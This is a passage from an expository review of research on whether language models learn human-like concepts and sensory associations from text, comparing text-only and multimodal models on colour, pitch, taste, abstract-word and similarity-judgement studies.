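
GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so it was not simply recalling codes. It did much worse when there were no relations to use. Its mistakes on colours were often near misses, such as "wine" for dark red. The colours it named were on average 96 units from the right one, compared with 175 for colour names picked at random. The much smaller GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing among the relevant words.

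These scores are low, even though the marking was generous enough to count "red" as correct for "deep Tuscan red". When Patel and Pavlick accepted any of three answers, GPT-3 was right about 60% of the time for positions and directions but only 34% for colours. Piantadosi and Hill cite this experiment and the one on colour names as evidence that text-trained models already have the right relations. It would be more accurate to say that the models of the time had some of them.

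The rotated worlds also bear on the dispute about reference. GPT-3's knowledge of how directions are related fitted a rotated world about as well as the real one, as Putnam's argument would suggest. GPT-3 needed only a few examples to tell which world was meant. This suggests that a model that knows how concepts are related needs very little help to connect them to something, but here it connected them only to more text. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that they could use only concepts that are easy to write as numbers, and that numbers would probably miss much of what a complex picture contains.

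### Six kinds of perception

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied much more than colour in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants are gone and have left only a huge archive of text, and ask how much the visitors could work out about what those inhabitants perceived. They could try something similar with human text and the GPT models of the time.

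The researchers compared the models' similarity judgements with people's in six areas. They collected new human data for pitch and consonants, so those results could not have been in the models' training data. The data for the other four areas came from earlier studies. The table gives the highest correlation any of the three models reached.

| Area | What people judged | What the model received | Correlation | Best model |
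|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | frequencies in hertz | .92 | GPT-4 |
| Colour | 14 colours | colour codes | .89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels | decibels | .89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded consonants | phonetic symbols | .57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as quinine | names | .54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | names | .42 | GPT-3.5 |

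GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained only on text, but GPT-4 was also trained on images, so the pitch and colour scores in the table are not evidence about text alone. However, all three models scored above .6 on pitch, colour and loudness.

Marjieh and colleagues began each prompt by explaining what people had described, such as pairs of colours identified by their codes. They then asked the model how similar the two items in each pair were, from 0 to 1, and gave three examples with people's ratings. For colour, these were two oranges (0.76), a yellowish and a bluish green (0.45), and red with light blue (0.02). A fourth pair followed, with its rating left blank for the model to fill in. The three examples were the same for every pair of colours, so the prompts included people's ratings for only 3 of the 91 possible pairs. The researchers asked the model about each pair ten times and averaged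 its ratings.

For loudness and taste, the human data were records of mistakes. If $p_{xy}$ is how often people identify $x$ as $y$, the similarity of the two is

$$s_{xy} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{xy}\,p_{yx}}{p_{xx}\,p_{yy}}}$$

For example, if people mistook each of two flavours for the other 20% of the time and identified each correctly 80% of the time, the similarity would be 0.25.

High correlations can hide odd mistakes, so Marjieh and colleagues also mapped the judgements using multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of similarities into a map by placing similar items close together. GPT-4's colour judgements produced the colour wheel. The map of its consonant judgements arranged the consonants by where in the mouth or throat people make them.

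The result for pitch was more striking. The number of semitones between two notes depends on the ratio of their frequencies:

$$n = 12\log_2\frac{f_2}{f_1}$$

Doubling a note's frequency raises it by 12 semitones, or one octave. Western listeners generally find notes less alike the further apart they are, except that notes an octave apart sound especially similar. The models' similarity ratings also rose at exactly 12 semitones. On a map made from the ratings of GPT-3, which was trained only on text, the notes formed a spiral that rises with pitch and completes one turn per octave. Psychologists had long used this spiral to describe how people hear pitch.

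Some of these results are stronger evidence than others that text conveys what perception is like. The models did best in the three areas where they received numbers, and some of that success came from the numbers themselves. In the code #ff5700, "ff" stands for 255 units of red, "57" for 87 units of green, and "00" for no blue. Engineers designed this system around human colour vision, so a program that only compared the amounts of red, green and blue could arrange hues in a circle. In the loudness task, tones with similar decibel values would sound alike. The spiral is harder to explain this way, because nothing about the numbers 262 and 523 implies that the notes sound alike, so GPT-3 must have learned this from what people write about music.

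No such shortcut was available for taste. Nothing in the words "quinine" and "acid" indicates how often people confuse them, so a text-only model's correlation of .54 for taste may be more informative than .89 for loudness. It's hard to say how good .54 is, since Marjieh and colleagues had no measure of how well people agreed about taste. For consonants, one half of the participants predicted the other half with a correlation of only .46, compared with .90 for pitch, so GPT-4's .57 for consonants was about as good as the data allowed. A model can exceed the correlation between halves because it is compared with the average of all participants, which is less noisy.

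GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved about as much on pitch, taste and consonants as it did on colour. Compared with the average of the two text-only models, its correlation with people's judgements was higher by .15 for colour, .16 for pitch, .16 for taste and .14 for consonants. It did not improve on loudness or timbre. If images had taught it what colours look like, we would expect colour to have improved most. Since photographs have no taste or pitch, Marjieh and colleagues attribute the gains to better training on text.

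That is the most likely explanation of the pattern, but the comparison was not controlled, because GPT-4 differed from the older models in far more than its access to images. A task that uses colour codes may also be a poor way to detect what a model has learned from photographs, because photographs are not labelled with those codes. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), the published version of the study, partly addresses this second concern by reporting that GPT-4's predictions correlated with human judgements whether it received direct visual input or only written descriptions.

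The researchers also asked the models to name 330 colours in English and in Russian, choosing from 15 names in each language. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*sinij*) and lighter blue (*goluboj*). Given the same codes, GPT-4 divided the blues in two when it answered in Russian. It usually called 33 colours *goluboj* and 18 *sinij*, whereas Russian speakers usually called 26 *goluboj* and 29 *sinij*. In English it chose "turquoise" for 46 colours, whereas people chose it for 15. So the model had learned how each language groups colours as well as how colours resemble one another, though it misplaced some of the boundaries.

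### Working out a concept from its definition

Most of these studies gave the model a word or a code, but many words, such as "bat", can refer to more than one concept. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. Just before it answers, the model should be in a state that represents the moon, however the description was phrased. The researchers recorded that state and treated it as the model's concept.

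The main model was Llama 3 70B, trained only to predict text, with no later training on human preferences. The test covered 1,854 everyday objects. After one example of a description paired with its word, the model correctly named about 80% of the objects from their descriptions, rising to 89% after 24 examples.

In one variation, Xu and colleagues included the description they were going to ask about in the prompt, but gave it a false label, such as a random string of letters or an unrelated word. When this was the only example, the model copied the false label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly ignored the false label and gave the right word. The correct examples had shown the model what sort of answer to give, and it could then find the right word rather than just look up the label in its prompt.

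RSA showed that adding examples also changed how the model arranged its concepts, but by less and less. The arrangement after one example correlated at .80 with the arrangement after 120, and the arrangement after 24 correlated at .97. Xu and colleagues tested 66 other models and found that the more accurate ones tended to arrange the concepts in similar ways. Models with arrangements closer to Llama 3 70B's usually did better on other tests of language and reasoning.

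The comparison with people began with 999 pairs of words from SimLex-999, which separates similarity from mere association. Coffee and cups, for example, are associated but not alike. A system that had learned only which words occur together would confuse the two relations. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, correlated with people's ratings at .46, while Llama 3 70B reached .78. The gap is good evidence that large models learn more than which words occur together, although similarity is not the same as inference.

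Llama 3 70B did less well on odd-one-out triplets. It agreed with people's choices 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for FastText. The ceiling, set by how consistently people chose, was 67.7%, so the model covered a little over half the distance between guessing (33.3%) and the ceiling. The participants had been looking at photographs, and the model did worst where they seemed to have chosen by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues note a parallel with people blind from birth, whose knowledge of animals differs from sighted people's most on colour.

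On other aspects of the concepts, the match was closer. The researchers sorted 962 objects into categories such as animals and food with 91% accuracy by assigning each object to the nearest group. They also ranked objects by specific properties. To rank animals by size, they subtracted the model's state for the smallest animal from its state for the largest and measured how far along the line between them every other animal lay. They did this for 52 combinations of category and property, such as animals by danger and clothing by age, and compared the rankings with people's. The median correlation was .82, and the weakest was for clothing by age.

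Xu and colleagues used the model's states to predict brain activity in three people who were looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions worked across much of the visual cortex, especially in areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. In the areas that process an image first, predictions based on people's own similarity judgements captured more of the activity than the model's did. This fits the model's errors on colour and texture, since it had learned a good deal about what kinds of things there are but less about what they look like.

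Xu and colleagues say that Piantadosi and Hill's claim about conceptual roles needed evidence that predicting text leads a model to the right roles, and they think their results support it. They caution that they produced these states by giving the model definitions and examples, and that a model writing ordinary text may not draw on them.

### What comes to mind unprompted

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) studied abstract words such as "justice", which name things nobody can see or touch. Psychologists who think concepts are rooted in experience hold that people understand these words partly through feelings, situations and other people. If so, people should mention them when they say what a word brings to mind.

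Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the instructions from two experiments that psychologists had carried out on people. In the first, participants listed four things that an abstract noun made them think of. For "sympathy", the instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as examples. A hug is something one can feel, friends are social, joy is an inner state, and the sun is only loosely associated with sympathy. A word's profile is the share of its answers that falls into each of these four kinds. In the second experiment, a guessing game, participants gave five clues to a word, and the clues were sorted into a different set of four kinds. The researchers ran each experiment ten times per model and measured how well the models' profiles correlated with people's across all the words.

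They also repeated an experiment in which people had rated how strongly they associated 751 nouns with each of 14 things, including colour, sound, emotion and morality.

| Task | Words | Best of the 21 models | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| List four properties | 293 abstract nouns | .38 | .97 |
| Give five clues | 235 abstract words | .37 | .92 |
| Give five clues | 119 concrete words | .53 | .92 |
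| Rate on 14 scales | 751 nouns | .76 | .87 |

The best models came fairly close to people when asked to rate a named quality, but not when asked to list what came to mind. The choice of words does not explain the difference. On 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, and using only the categories the tasks shared, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. The gap was even wider under representational similarity analysis, which compared the models' distance tables with people's. Using all the words in each task, the average correlation was .68 for ratings and .08 for listed properties.

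In the first experiment, inner states made up about 33% of people's answers and 14% of GPT-5.4's, while verbal associations made up about 26% of people's and 45% of GPT-5.4's. The models were much more like one another than like people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only model from 2024, had the highest score, while several of the newest models ranked near the bottom.

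Some of the gap could have come from the method. Chlapanis and colleagues used another language model to sort the answers, but the correlations hardly changed when two of the researchers sorted some of them by hand. In the first experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may have lowered the scores, but the second experiment found a similar gap with English words. The human figures also describe groups, and one person's four answers would match the average much less closely. Ten runs of one model are not equivalent to ten people, but pooling answers from all 21 models raised the correlation only to .39.

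Later training on conversations explains part of the gap. Two models trained only to predict text reached .41 and .45 when Chlapanis and colleagues gave them three examples instead of one. Both mentioned inner states more often than their conversational versions did, but less often than people did. The limit of .38 therefore applies to models trained to act as assistants, not to everything a model can learn from text.

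Changing the instructions had mixed effects. Telling the models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from .27 to .34 but did not help GPT-5.4. Asking them to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing in question made the answers of all three tested models less like people's, which is not surprising, since a model has no such moments and has to make them up.

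### Whether the roles are there

On Block's account of conceptual role semantics, a thought's role includes the effects it would have in other circumstances, such as being asked a direct question. If the word "grief" leads a model to a high rating for emotion and a low one for colour, those links belong to its concept of grief, even if the word alone would never make the model think of tears. The ratings therefore count in favour of Piantadosi and Hill's claim that models have important parts of human conceptual roles, and against the view that models have only learned facts about human concepts.

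Models seem able to learn from text which words relate to the senses, if they are good enough. Ratings from Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, correlated with people's at .81 on average across the five sensory scales, which included taste, touch and sound. For a Llama model of the same size, the correlation was −.16, while for the 70-billion-parameter version it was .73. Movement was harder, and some of the newest models scored close to zero on it.

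But a concept's role also includes the thoughts it leads to when nobody asks a specific question, and in this the models differ from people. They have the knowledge but make less use of it, like the blind participants who could name the colours of fruit but did not sort fruit by colour. If meaning is conceptual role, then the models' concepts of justice and grief overlap with ours but are not the same.

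The importance of this difference depends on how well a list of associations reflects a role. Harman and Block cared about inference and decisions, which neither experiment tested. Someone who responds to "justice" with "court" and "judge" may still know that injustice makes people angry, and may act on that knowledge. The listing task measures which associations come up first, and for people that probably depends a good deal on their experiences. Stronger evidence against the claim about roles would be if models failed to use what they know about emotion when it mattered, for instance when predicting how a bereaved friend would react to a joke.

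Chlapanis and colleagues broke down the internal activity of two Gemma 3 models into features, as Hanna and Ameisen had done for planning. Some features tracked people's ratings for qualities such as emotion, even when the model was about to list properties. Amplifying one that tracked social content raised the share of social properties by about 15 percentage points. So the information was present and could affect the answers, but it normally had less influence than it seems to have in people. Artificially amplifying a feature did not make the models' answers match people's, and the researchers regard this part of their work as exploratory.

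*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Siddharth Suresh and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that a model's concepts depend unusually heavily on how one asks about them. In its experiment, people's concepts had much the same structure across tasks, while a model's varied more. The items were tools and reptiles or amphibians, as *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* points out, so the problem is not confined to abstract words.

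In the guessing game, every model matched people better on concrete words than on abstract ones. This is also awkward for Piantadosi and Hill, who used "justice" as an example of a word whose meaning owes little to reference. One would expect a text-only model to do best on such words. However, Chlapanis and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of ratings for about 4,400 words, in which models matched people better on non-sensory qualities than on sensory ones. Both results can be true, because people may agree that justice has little to do with the senses and still think of particular scenes and feelings when they hear the word.

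The gap in free listing also appears in models that accept images, which include most of the newest models in the study. In the two closest pairs, the versions of Qwen3 with vision matched people slightly less well than the versions without it. Those versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that training on images worsens the match, but it suggests that such training is not enough to teach a model whatever leads people to name a feeling when given "grief".

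## Comparisons between existing text-only and multimodal models

Training on images might do a lot for a model's concept of a lemon but little for its concept of grief. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from two text-only models with ratings from two models also trained on images. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who had Llama 3 70B name objects from descriptions.) Xu, Peng and colleagues concluded that training on images makes a model's ratings more like people's, mainly where sight is involved. Other studies of existing models have found no benefit or a small disadvantage.

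### Ratings of 4,442 words

The human data came from two large collections of ratings. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words on qualities such as how pleasant, how exciting and how easy to imagine each thing is. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words on how strongly they experience each concept through six senses and through movement of five parts of the body. The sixth sense was interoception, the awareness of sensations inside the body, such as hunger. The two collections share 4,442 words.

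Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models from 2023. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were text-only, and GPT-4 and Gemini were multimodal, but all four received only text. When asked how strongly they experienced something, the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. The ratings are therefore the models' estimates of human experience.

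People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared models with individuals. For each quality, they measured how well one person's ratings correlated with another person's and with a model's. They counted a model as human-level unless there was good evidence that it agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of rating | Comparisons at human level | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
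|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven qualities such as pleasantness and size | 16 of 28 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Six senses | 4 of 24 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement of five body parts | 2 of 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 produced all six human-level results for the senses and movement. Gemini, which was also trained on images, produced none. Relative to how much people agreed with one another, Gemini was further from people than the text-only GPT-3.5 on all six senses, including vision. The other differences between OpenAI's and Google's models mattered more than whatever images contributed.

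Too little data does not explain the lower scores for the senses. Xu and colleagues had only 105 pairs of people to compare for each sense, against 22,730 for each of the Glasgow qualities. Having fewer pairs makes it harder to prove that a model falls short, so the shortage should have made the models look better on the senses. The pattern also held when the researchers accounted for how concrete each word was.

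Representational similarity analysis gave less consistent results. OpenAI's models matched people only slightly less well on the senses than on the Glasgow qualities, but much less well on movement. Google's models matched people much less well on the senses than on the Glasgow qualities, and did about as poorly on movement as on the senses. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or concepts of movement may depend more on actually moving. If the first explanation is right, text could in principle supply what is missing.

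### Whether images explain GPT-4's gains

If training on images helped GPT-4, it should have improved most on the qualities closest to vision. To test this, Xu and colleagues first measured each quality's visual association, which is how strongly people's ratings for it correlate with their ratings for vision. It was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine, 0.62 for concreteness and only 0.01 for taste. They then calculated GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 on each quality from the two models' correlations with people, $r$:

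$$\text{gain} = z(r_{\text{GPT-4}}) - z(r_{\text{GPT-3.5}}), \qquad z(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The function $z$ stretches the top of the scale, where there is less room to improve. On concreteness, the correlation rose from .71 for GPT-3.5 to .93 for GPT-4, a gain of 0.77 in $z$. On pleasantness, it rose from .90 to .93, a gain of 0.19 in $z$.

For the two OpenAI models, a straight line relating gain to visual association accounted for 70% of the variation in gain across the 18 qualities (R² = 0.70). For Gemini's gains over PaLM, the line accounted for 26% and was less than half as steep. The first version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), covered only the OpenAI models, so the Google models provided a second test, in which the relationship held but was much weaker.

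An R² of 0.70 means that GPT-4 generally improved more on the more visual qualities, not that images caused 70% of its improvement. Anything else that helped most with those qualities would produce the same result, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, cite estimates that GPT-4 had about ten times as many parameters.

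Touch shows how this could mislead. It has a strong visual association, because people can see most of the things they can touch, and GPT-4 improved on it a great deal. But when Lee and colleagues tested a slightly later version of GPT-3.5, its touch ratings were hardly usable. They averaged 3.97 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for people's ratings of the same words. Touch was also the strongest sense, or tied for strongest, for 41% of the words in the model's ratings, compared with 2% in people's. The model had probably misapplied the scale, and a more capable model could correct that without being trained on images.

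Xu and colleagues' measure of visual association is also odd because it ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative. Interoception counts as one of the more visual qualities because words that score high on it tend to score low on vision. It's not obvious why photographs should teach a model which words people associate with hunger or a racing heart.

Taste is an exception to the pattern. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement on taste by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Taste improved the most of the 18 qualities on this measure, although it has almost no association with vision. Most of the others do fit the pattern here, so the link with vision may be real. But something other than images must have improved the taste ratings, and it could have improved the others as well.

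Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, describing the analysis as a pilot and noting that companies do not disclose enough about how they train these models. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take as further evidence that language models struggle with the senses and movement. The result is at least as relevant to the role of images, because DeepSeek-V3 takes only text and its developers have not reported training it on images. If it matches GPT-4 on vision and imageability as well as overall, a model can make the same gains without images.

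In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcomed language models as a tool for separating what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts. This works only if the compared models differ in one kind of experience and little else, and neither pair met that condition.

### Later models and the same ratings

To make a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-4. GPT-4o can process sound and video as well as text and images, and they judged from its price that it was unlikely to be much larger than GPT-4. If the additional kinds of input help, GPT-4o should match people better than GPT-4 does. They asked both models, along with GPT-3.5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to rate 3,611 words from the Lancaster norms on the six senses. The table gives each model's rank correlation with people's average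 ratings. The last column shows how well the averages of two groups of ten people agreed.

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | .36 | .33 | .69 | .44 | .70 |
| Touch | −.10 | .38 | .70 | .60 | .76 |
| Hearing | .54 | .63 | .71 | .69 | .78 |
| Interoception | .55 | .55 | .66 | .73 | .71 |
| Smell | .26 | .45 | .57 | .58 | .56 |
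| Taste | .39 | .40 | .47 | .48 | .47 |

GPT-4o was much worse than GPT-4 on vision and no better on hearing, even though it can process sound. Its clearest advantage was in interoception, which no camera or microphone records. GPT-4o-mini accepts images but did no better on vision than the text-only GPT-3.5. Model size seems to have mattered more than the kinds of input, since the two large models beat the two small ones on nearly every sense.

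This comparison is also imperfect. GPT-4 had already been trained on images, so the comparison can only show what further multimodal training adds. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more multimodal training reliably makes a model's ratings more like those of humans.

The low figures for taste and smell are partly due to the scoring method. People give most words a taste rating close to zero, so a rank correlation depends heavily on small differences, such as whether "treaty" scores slightly above or below "Wednesday". The two groups of people correlated with each other at only .47, and GPT-4 matched that. These figures therefore don't show that GPT-4 had learned less about taste than about hearing.

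In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on eight models, most small enough to download and run on one computer. They too found that the models matched people better on the Glasgow qualities than on the senses, and that the three multimodal models were no better than the rest on vision. One of the three, Llama 3.2 11B, was unlikely to do better, because Meta added image components to an existing text model without changing that model's weights.

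Conde and colleagues give the word "lemon" as an example of a failure. People rated it 4.45 out of 5 for taste, and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Gemma 2 9B, a text-only model from Google, gave it 0.01. A lack of senses can't explain this, because text often mentions the taste of lemons and other text-only models have learned about it. The prompt may be part of the reason, because the researchers asked each model how far "you" experience the word by tasting, and for a model the literal answer is not at all.

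Text-only models have also improved since 2023. Qwen3 8B's sensory ratings in the study by Chlapanis and colleagues aren't directly comparable with GPT-3.5's, because the words and scales were different. But Qwen's ratings are evidence against the general conclusion that text-only models cannot learn which concepts people associate with which senses. The weakness on movement has been more persistent.

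### Seventy-seven models and 128 objects

When a study compares only two models, its result could be due to a difference other than the one being studied. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) instead tested 77 openly available models and used statistics to separate the effects of the models' features.

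They chose 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a grapefruit, and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to lion: banjo or grapefruit?" From the answers they calculated a point for each object in a space of 30 dimensions, placing objects closer together if the model tended to choose them as similar. They then used a Procrustes fit to lay this arrangement over one from people. The human arrangement came from 12,340 people who had picked the odd one out of three photographed objects, 4.7 million times in all. The score is the share of the human arrangement that the model's arrangement reproduces:

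$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distance left after the fit}}{\text{total squared spread of the human points}}$$

A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The best model, Qwen2.5 14B, scored 0.49.

On average, multimodal models scored about the same as text-only ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (t = 0.34). When Studdiford and colleagues controlled for other features of the models, such as their size and whether they had been trained to follow instructions, multimodal training was associated with lower scores (β = −0.102). They suggest that current ways of training on images may make models less like people.

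The negative result is fragile. The effect is 1.96 times its standard error of 0.052, right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Studdiford and colleagues also warn that their set contained few multimodal models. Two of Google's models show how much results can depend on which versions a study includes.

| Model | Trained on images | Score before training to follow instructions | Score afterwards |
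|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | no | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | 0.143 | 0.460 |

Adding images seems very harmful if we compare the early versions, but slightly helpful if we compare the finished ones. The early version of Gemma 3 probably knew about lions and banjos but had trouble with the format of the question, since the model is unlikely to have learned about them while learning to follow instructions. Across all 77 models, training to follow instructions was the best predictor of a high score.

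The closest to a matched pair are Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 0.457, and its relative Phi-3.5-vision, which scored 0.400. Images may not explain the difference. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) notes that further training changes a model's internal states whether it uses text alone or adds another modality. Isolating the effect of images would require a third model given the same amount of further training on text.

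Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which accepts images and is far more capable than the open models, but several of the open models matched people better. The much older FastText did surprisingly well for its size. Scores on this measure barely reflect the advances of the past decade, so it may not be sensitive to what images add.

### When the models see pictures

In all the comparisons so far, the multimodal models answered questions about written words. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave their main multimodal model photographs instead. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from this model and from a text-only one, which received written descriptions. The 128 objects and the human judgements in Studdiford and colleagues' test come from the same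 collection.

Du and colleagues used each model's choices to calculate an embedding of 66 numbers for every object. Objects of the same kind were close together, as they are in people's judgements. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reported that these numbers were strongly correlated with activity in areas of the human brain that respond to particular categories. It also reported that, among the several models the researchers compared, the multimodal ones made choices more like people's.

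One would expect this result if images enrich concepts, but a simpler explanation is that the multimodal model had information about the particular pictures that the text-only model lacked. Suppose that people see photographs of a red umbrella, a tomato and a lettuce, and some of them pick the lettuce because it's green. A model that receives the photographs can do the same, but one that receives only the word "umbrella" can't, however good its concept of an umbrella, because umbrellas come in many colours. To find out whether training on images had changed the multimodal model's concepts, one would have to give both models the same words.

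Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 visitors to their website which of two pairs of items was more alike. Each person judged 25 comparisons, some using only words, some only pictures and some a mix of the two. The researchers then tested 12 embedding models, which turn an item into a list of numbers rather than writing text. They took the pair whose lists were closer together as a model's answer. With two options, guessing would agree with people half the time.

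The seven text-only models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons, and the five multimodal models on 52% to 57%. But the text-only models judged only words, while the figures for the multimodal models combine all three kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | Text-only models | Multimodal models |
|---|---|---|
| Words with words | 57% to 69% | their lowest scores, some below 50% |
| Words with pictures | not tested | 52% to 56% |
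| Pictures with pictures | not tested | 59% to 64% |

The gap was therefore wider on words, the only task given to both groups of models, than in the overall figures. Li and colleagues think that fitting words and pictures into one space may leave less room for fine distinctions between words. They may be right, but the text-only models also had the advantage of being built to compare the meanings of texts, whereas the multimodal ones, versions of CLIP and the similar SigLIP, were trained to match pictures with captions. We can infer little from this result about models such as GPT-4, which were trained on an enormous amount of text as well as on images.

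The human judgements are also a weak standard here. Li and colleagues paired words at random, so a participant might have had to decide whether "lemon" is more like "treaty" than "horse" is like "winter". When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed only 53% of the time. The study also used only 100 different word comparisons, so each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

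### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less once one separates what the multimodal models received from what the researchers measured.

| Study | What the multimodal models received | What researchers compared with people | Did multimodal models do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | words | ratings on 18 qualities | yes, mostly on the more visual ones |
| Lee and colleagues | words | ratings on six senses | GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 |
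| Conde and colleagues | words | ratings on 13 qualities | not on vision |
| Studdiford and colleagues | words | overall arrangement of 128 objects | no |
| Li and colleagues | words and pictures | which of two pairs is more alike | not on words |
| Du and colleagues | photographs | which of three objects is the odd one out | yes |

Pictures clearly help a model that receives them during the test, at least when people were also looking at pictures. When the models receive only words, the only positive result is from Xu and colleagues, but their multimodal models were also newer and generally more capable than the text-only ones.

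The choice of measure also matters. Xu and colleagues asked about vision directly, so their measure could detect a small improvement in what a model had learned about appearances. Studdiford and colleagues used an overall comparison of 128 objects, which mostly rewards a model for separating broad categories, such as animals from furniture and food from vehicles. Models learn these distinctions very well from text. If a model learned from images exactly how yellow lemons are, its representation of a lemon might move slightly closer to that of a grapefruit, but the score would hardly change. The result is therefore good evidence that images do not transform a model's concepts, but weak evidence that they add nothing to its visual concepts.

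The wording of the task can affect results as much as any difference between models. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of .33 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision and people's. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found −.08 for the same model and human norms, using a different selection of words and their own procedure. That difference of about .4 is larger than the one Lee and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on vision.

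Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its match with people's ratings, measured by representational similarity analysis, rose from .19 to .72. Training it on Dutch ratings instead raised the match on English words to .58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the match for movement from .11 to .35.

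GPT-4o-mini must already have had a good deal of information about what the new words stand for, even those in another language, because the few thousand ratings it was trained on don't show how strongly people associate other words with sound or touch. The further training probably taught it mostly how to express that information on the rating scale. A low score from a model without this training is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information, which weakens the case that GPT-3.5 and PaLM did badly on the senses because they were trained only on text. But GPT-4o-mini had also been trained on images, so its information could have come partly from them. Repeating the experiment with a text-only model would show how much of it text can supply.

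## Experiments that add vision and hold the rest fixed

To isolate what pictures contribute, researchers need to compare two models with the same design, size and training text, only one of which also learns from pictures. They can train small models this way. For large models, the closest comparison is between a finished text-only model and a version of it that developers trained further on pictures. Most of this work is newer than the evidence Piantadosi and Hill relied on in 2022, which came from less closely matched comparisons.

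### The evidence available in 2022

Piantadosi and Hill wrote that models trained on several kinds of data match human judgements better than models trained on text alone, and they cited two studies. Felix Hill co-authored the first, *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data* (Hill, Cho and Korhonen, 2016), which compared ways of turning a sentence into a list of numbers. One system learned to predict, from a photograph's caption, the numbers that a vision network had computed from the photograph. The researchers then checked whether sentences that people rated as similar also got similar numbers.

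This system's rank correlation with people's ratings was .78 on pairs of image captions, slightly ahead of the best text-only system at .75. Across all six kinds of sentence in the test, including news and tweets, its correlation was only .46, while the same design trained on dictionary definitions instead of captions and photographs reached .62. The picture-trained system was the only one that had learned from captions, so its small lead on caption pairs may have come from the wording of captions and not from the photographs. The study therefore gives little support to the general statement.

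De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind*, provide better evidence. They began with word2vec, which like FastText gives each word one fixed embedding, and trained it on about 2.2 billion words of subtitles, books, blogs and simple encyclopedia articles. For each concrete noun they also took at least 50 photographs, passed them through a vision network and averaged the results. They scaled both lists of numbers to length 1 and joined them end to end, giving the pictures a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

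$$m = \big((1-\beta)\,v_{\text{text}},\;\; \beta\,v_{\text{image}}\big)$$

If two words have similarity $s_{\text{text}}$ in the text model and $s_{\text{image}}$ in the image model, their similarity in the combined model works out as a weighted average:

$$s = \frac{(1-\beta)^2\, s_{\text{text}} + \beta^2\, s_{\text{image}}}{(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^2}$$

For example, if "falcon" and "penguin" had a similarity of 0.6 in text and 0.2 in pictures, equal weights would give 0.4. The combined model averages the similarity scores of two separate models and leaves the text embeddings unchanged. It can therefore show that pictures contain something the text embeddings lack, but not that seeing pictures improves what a model learns from words.

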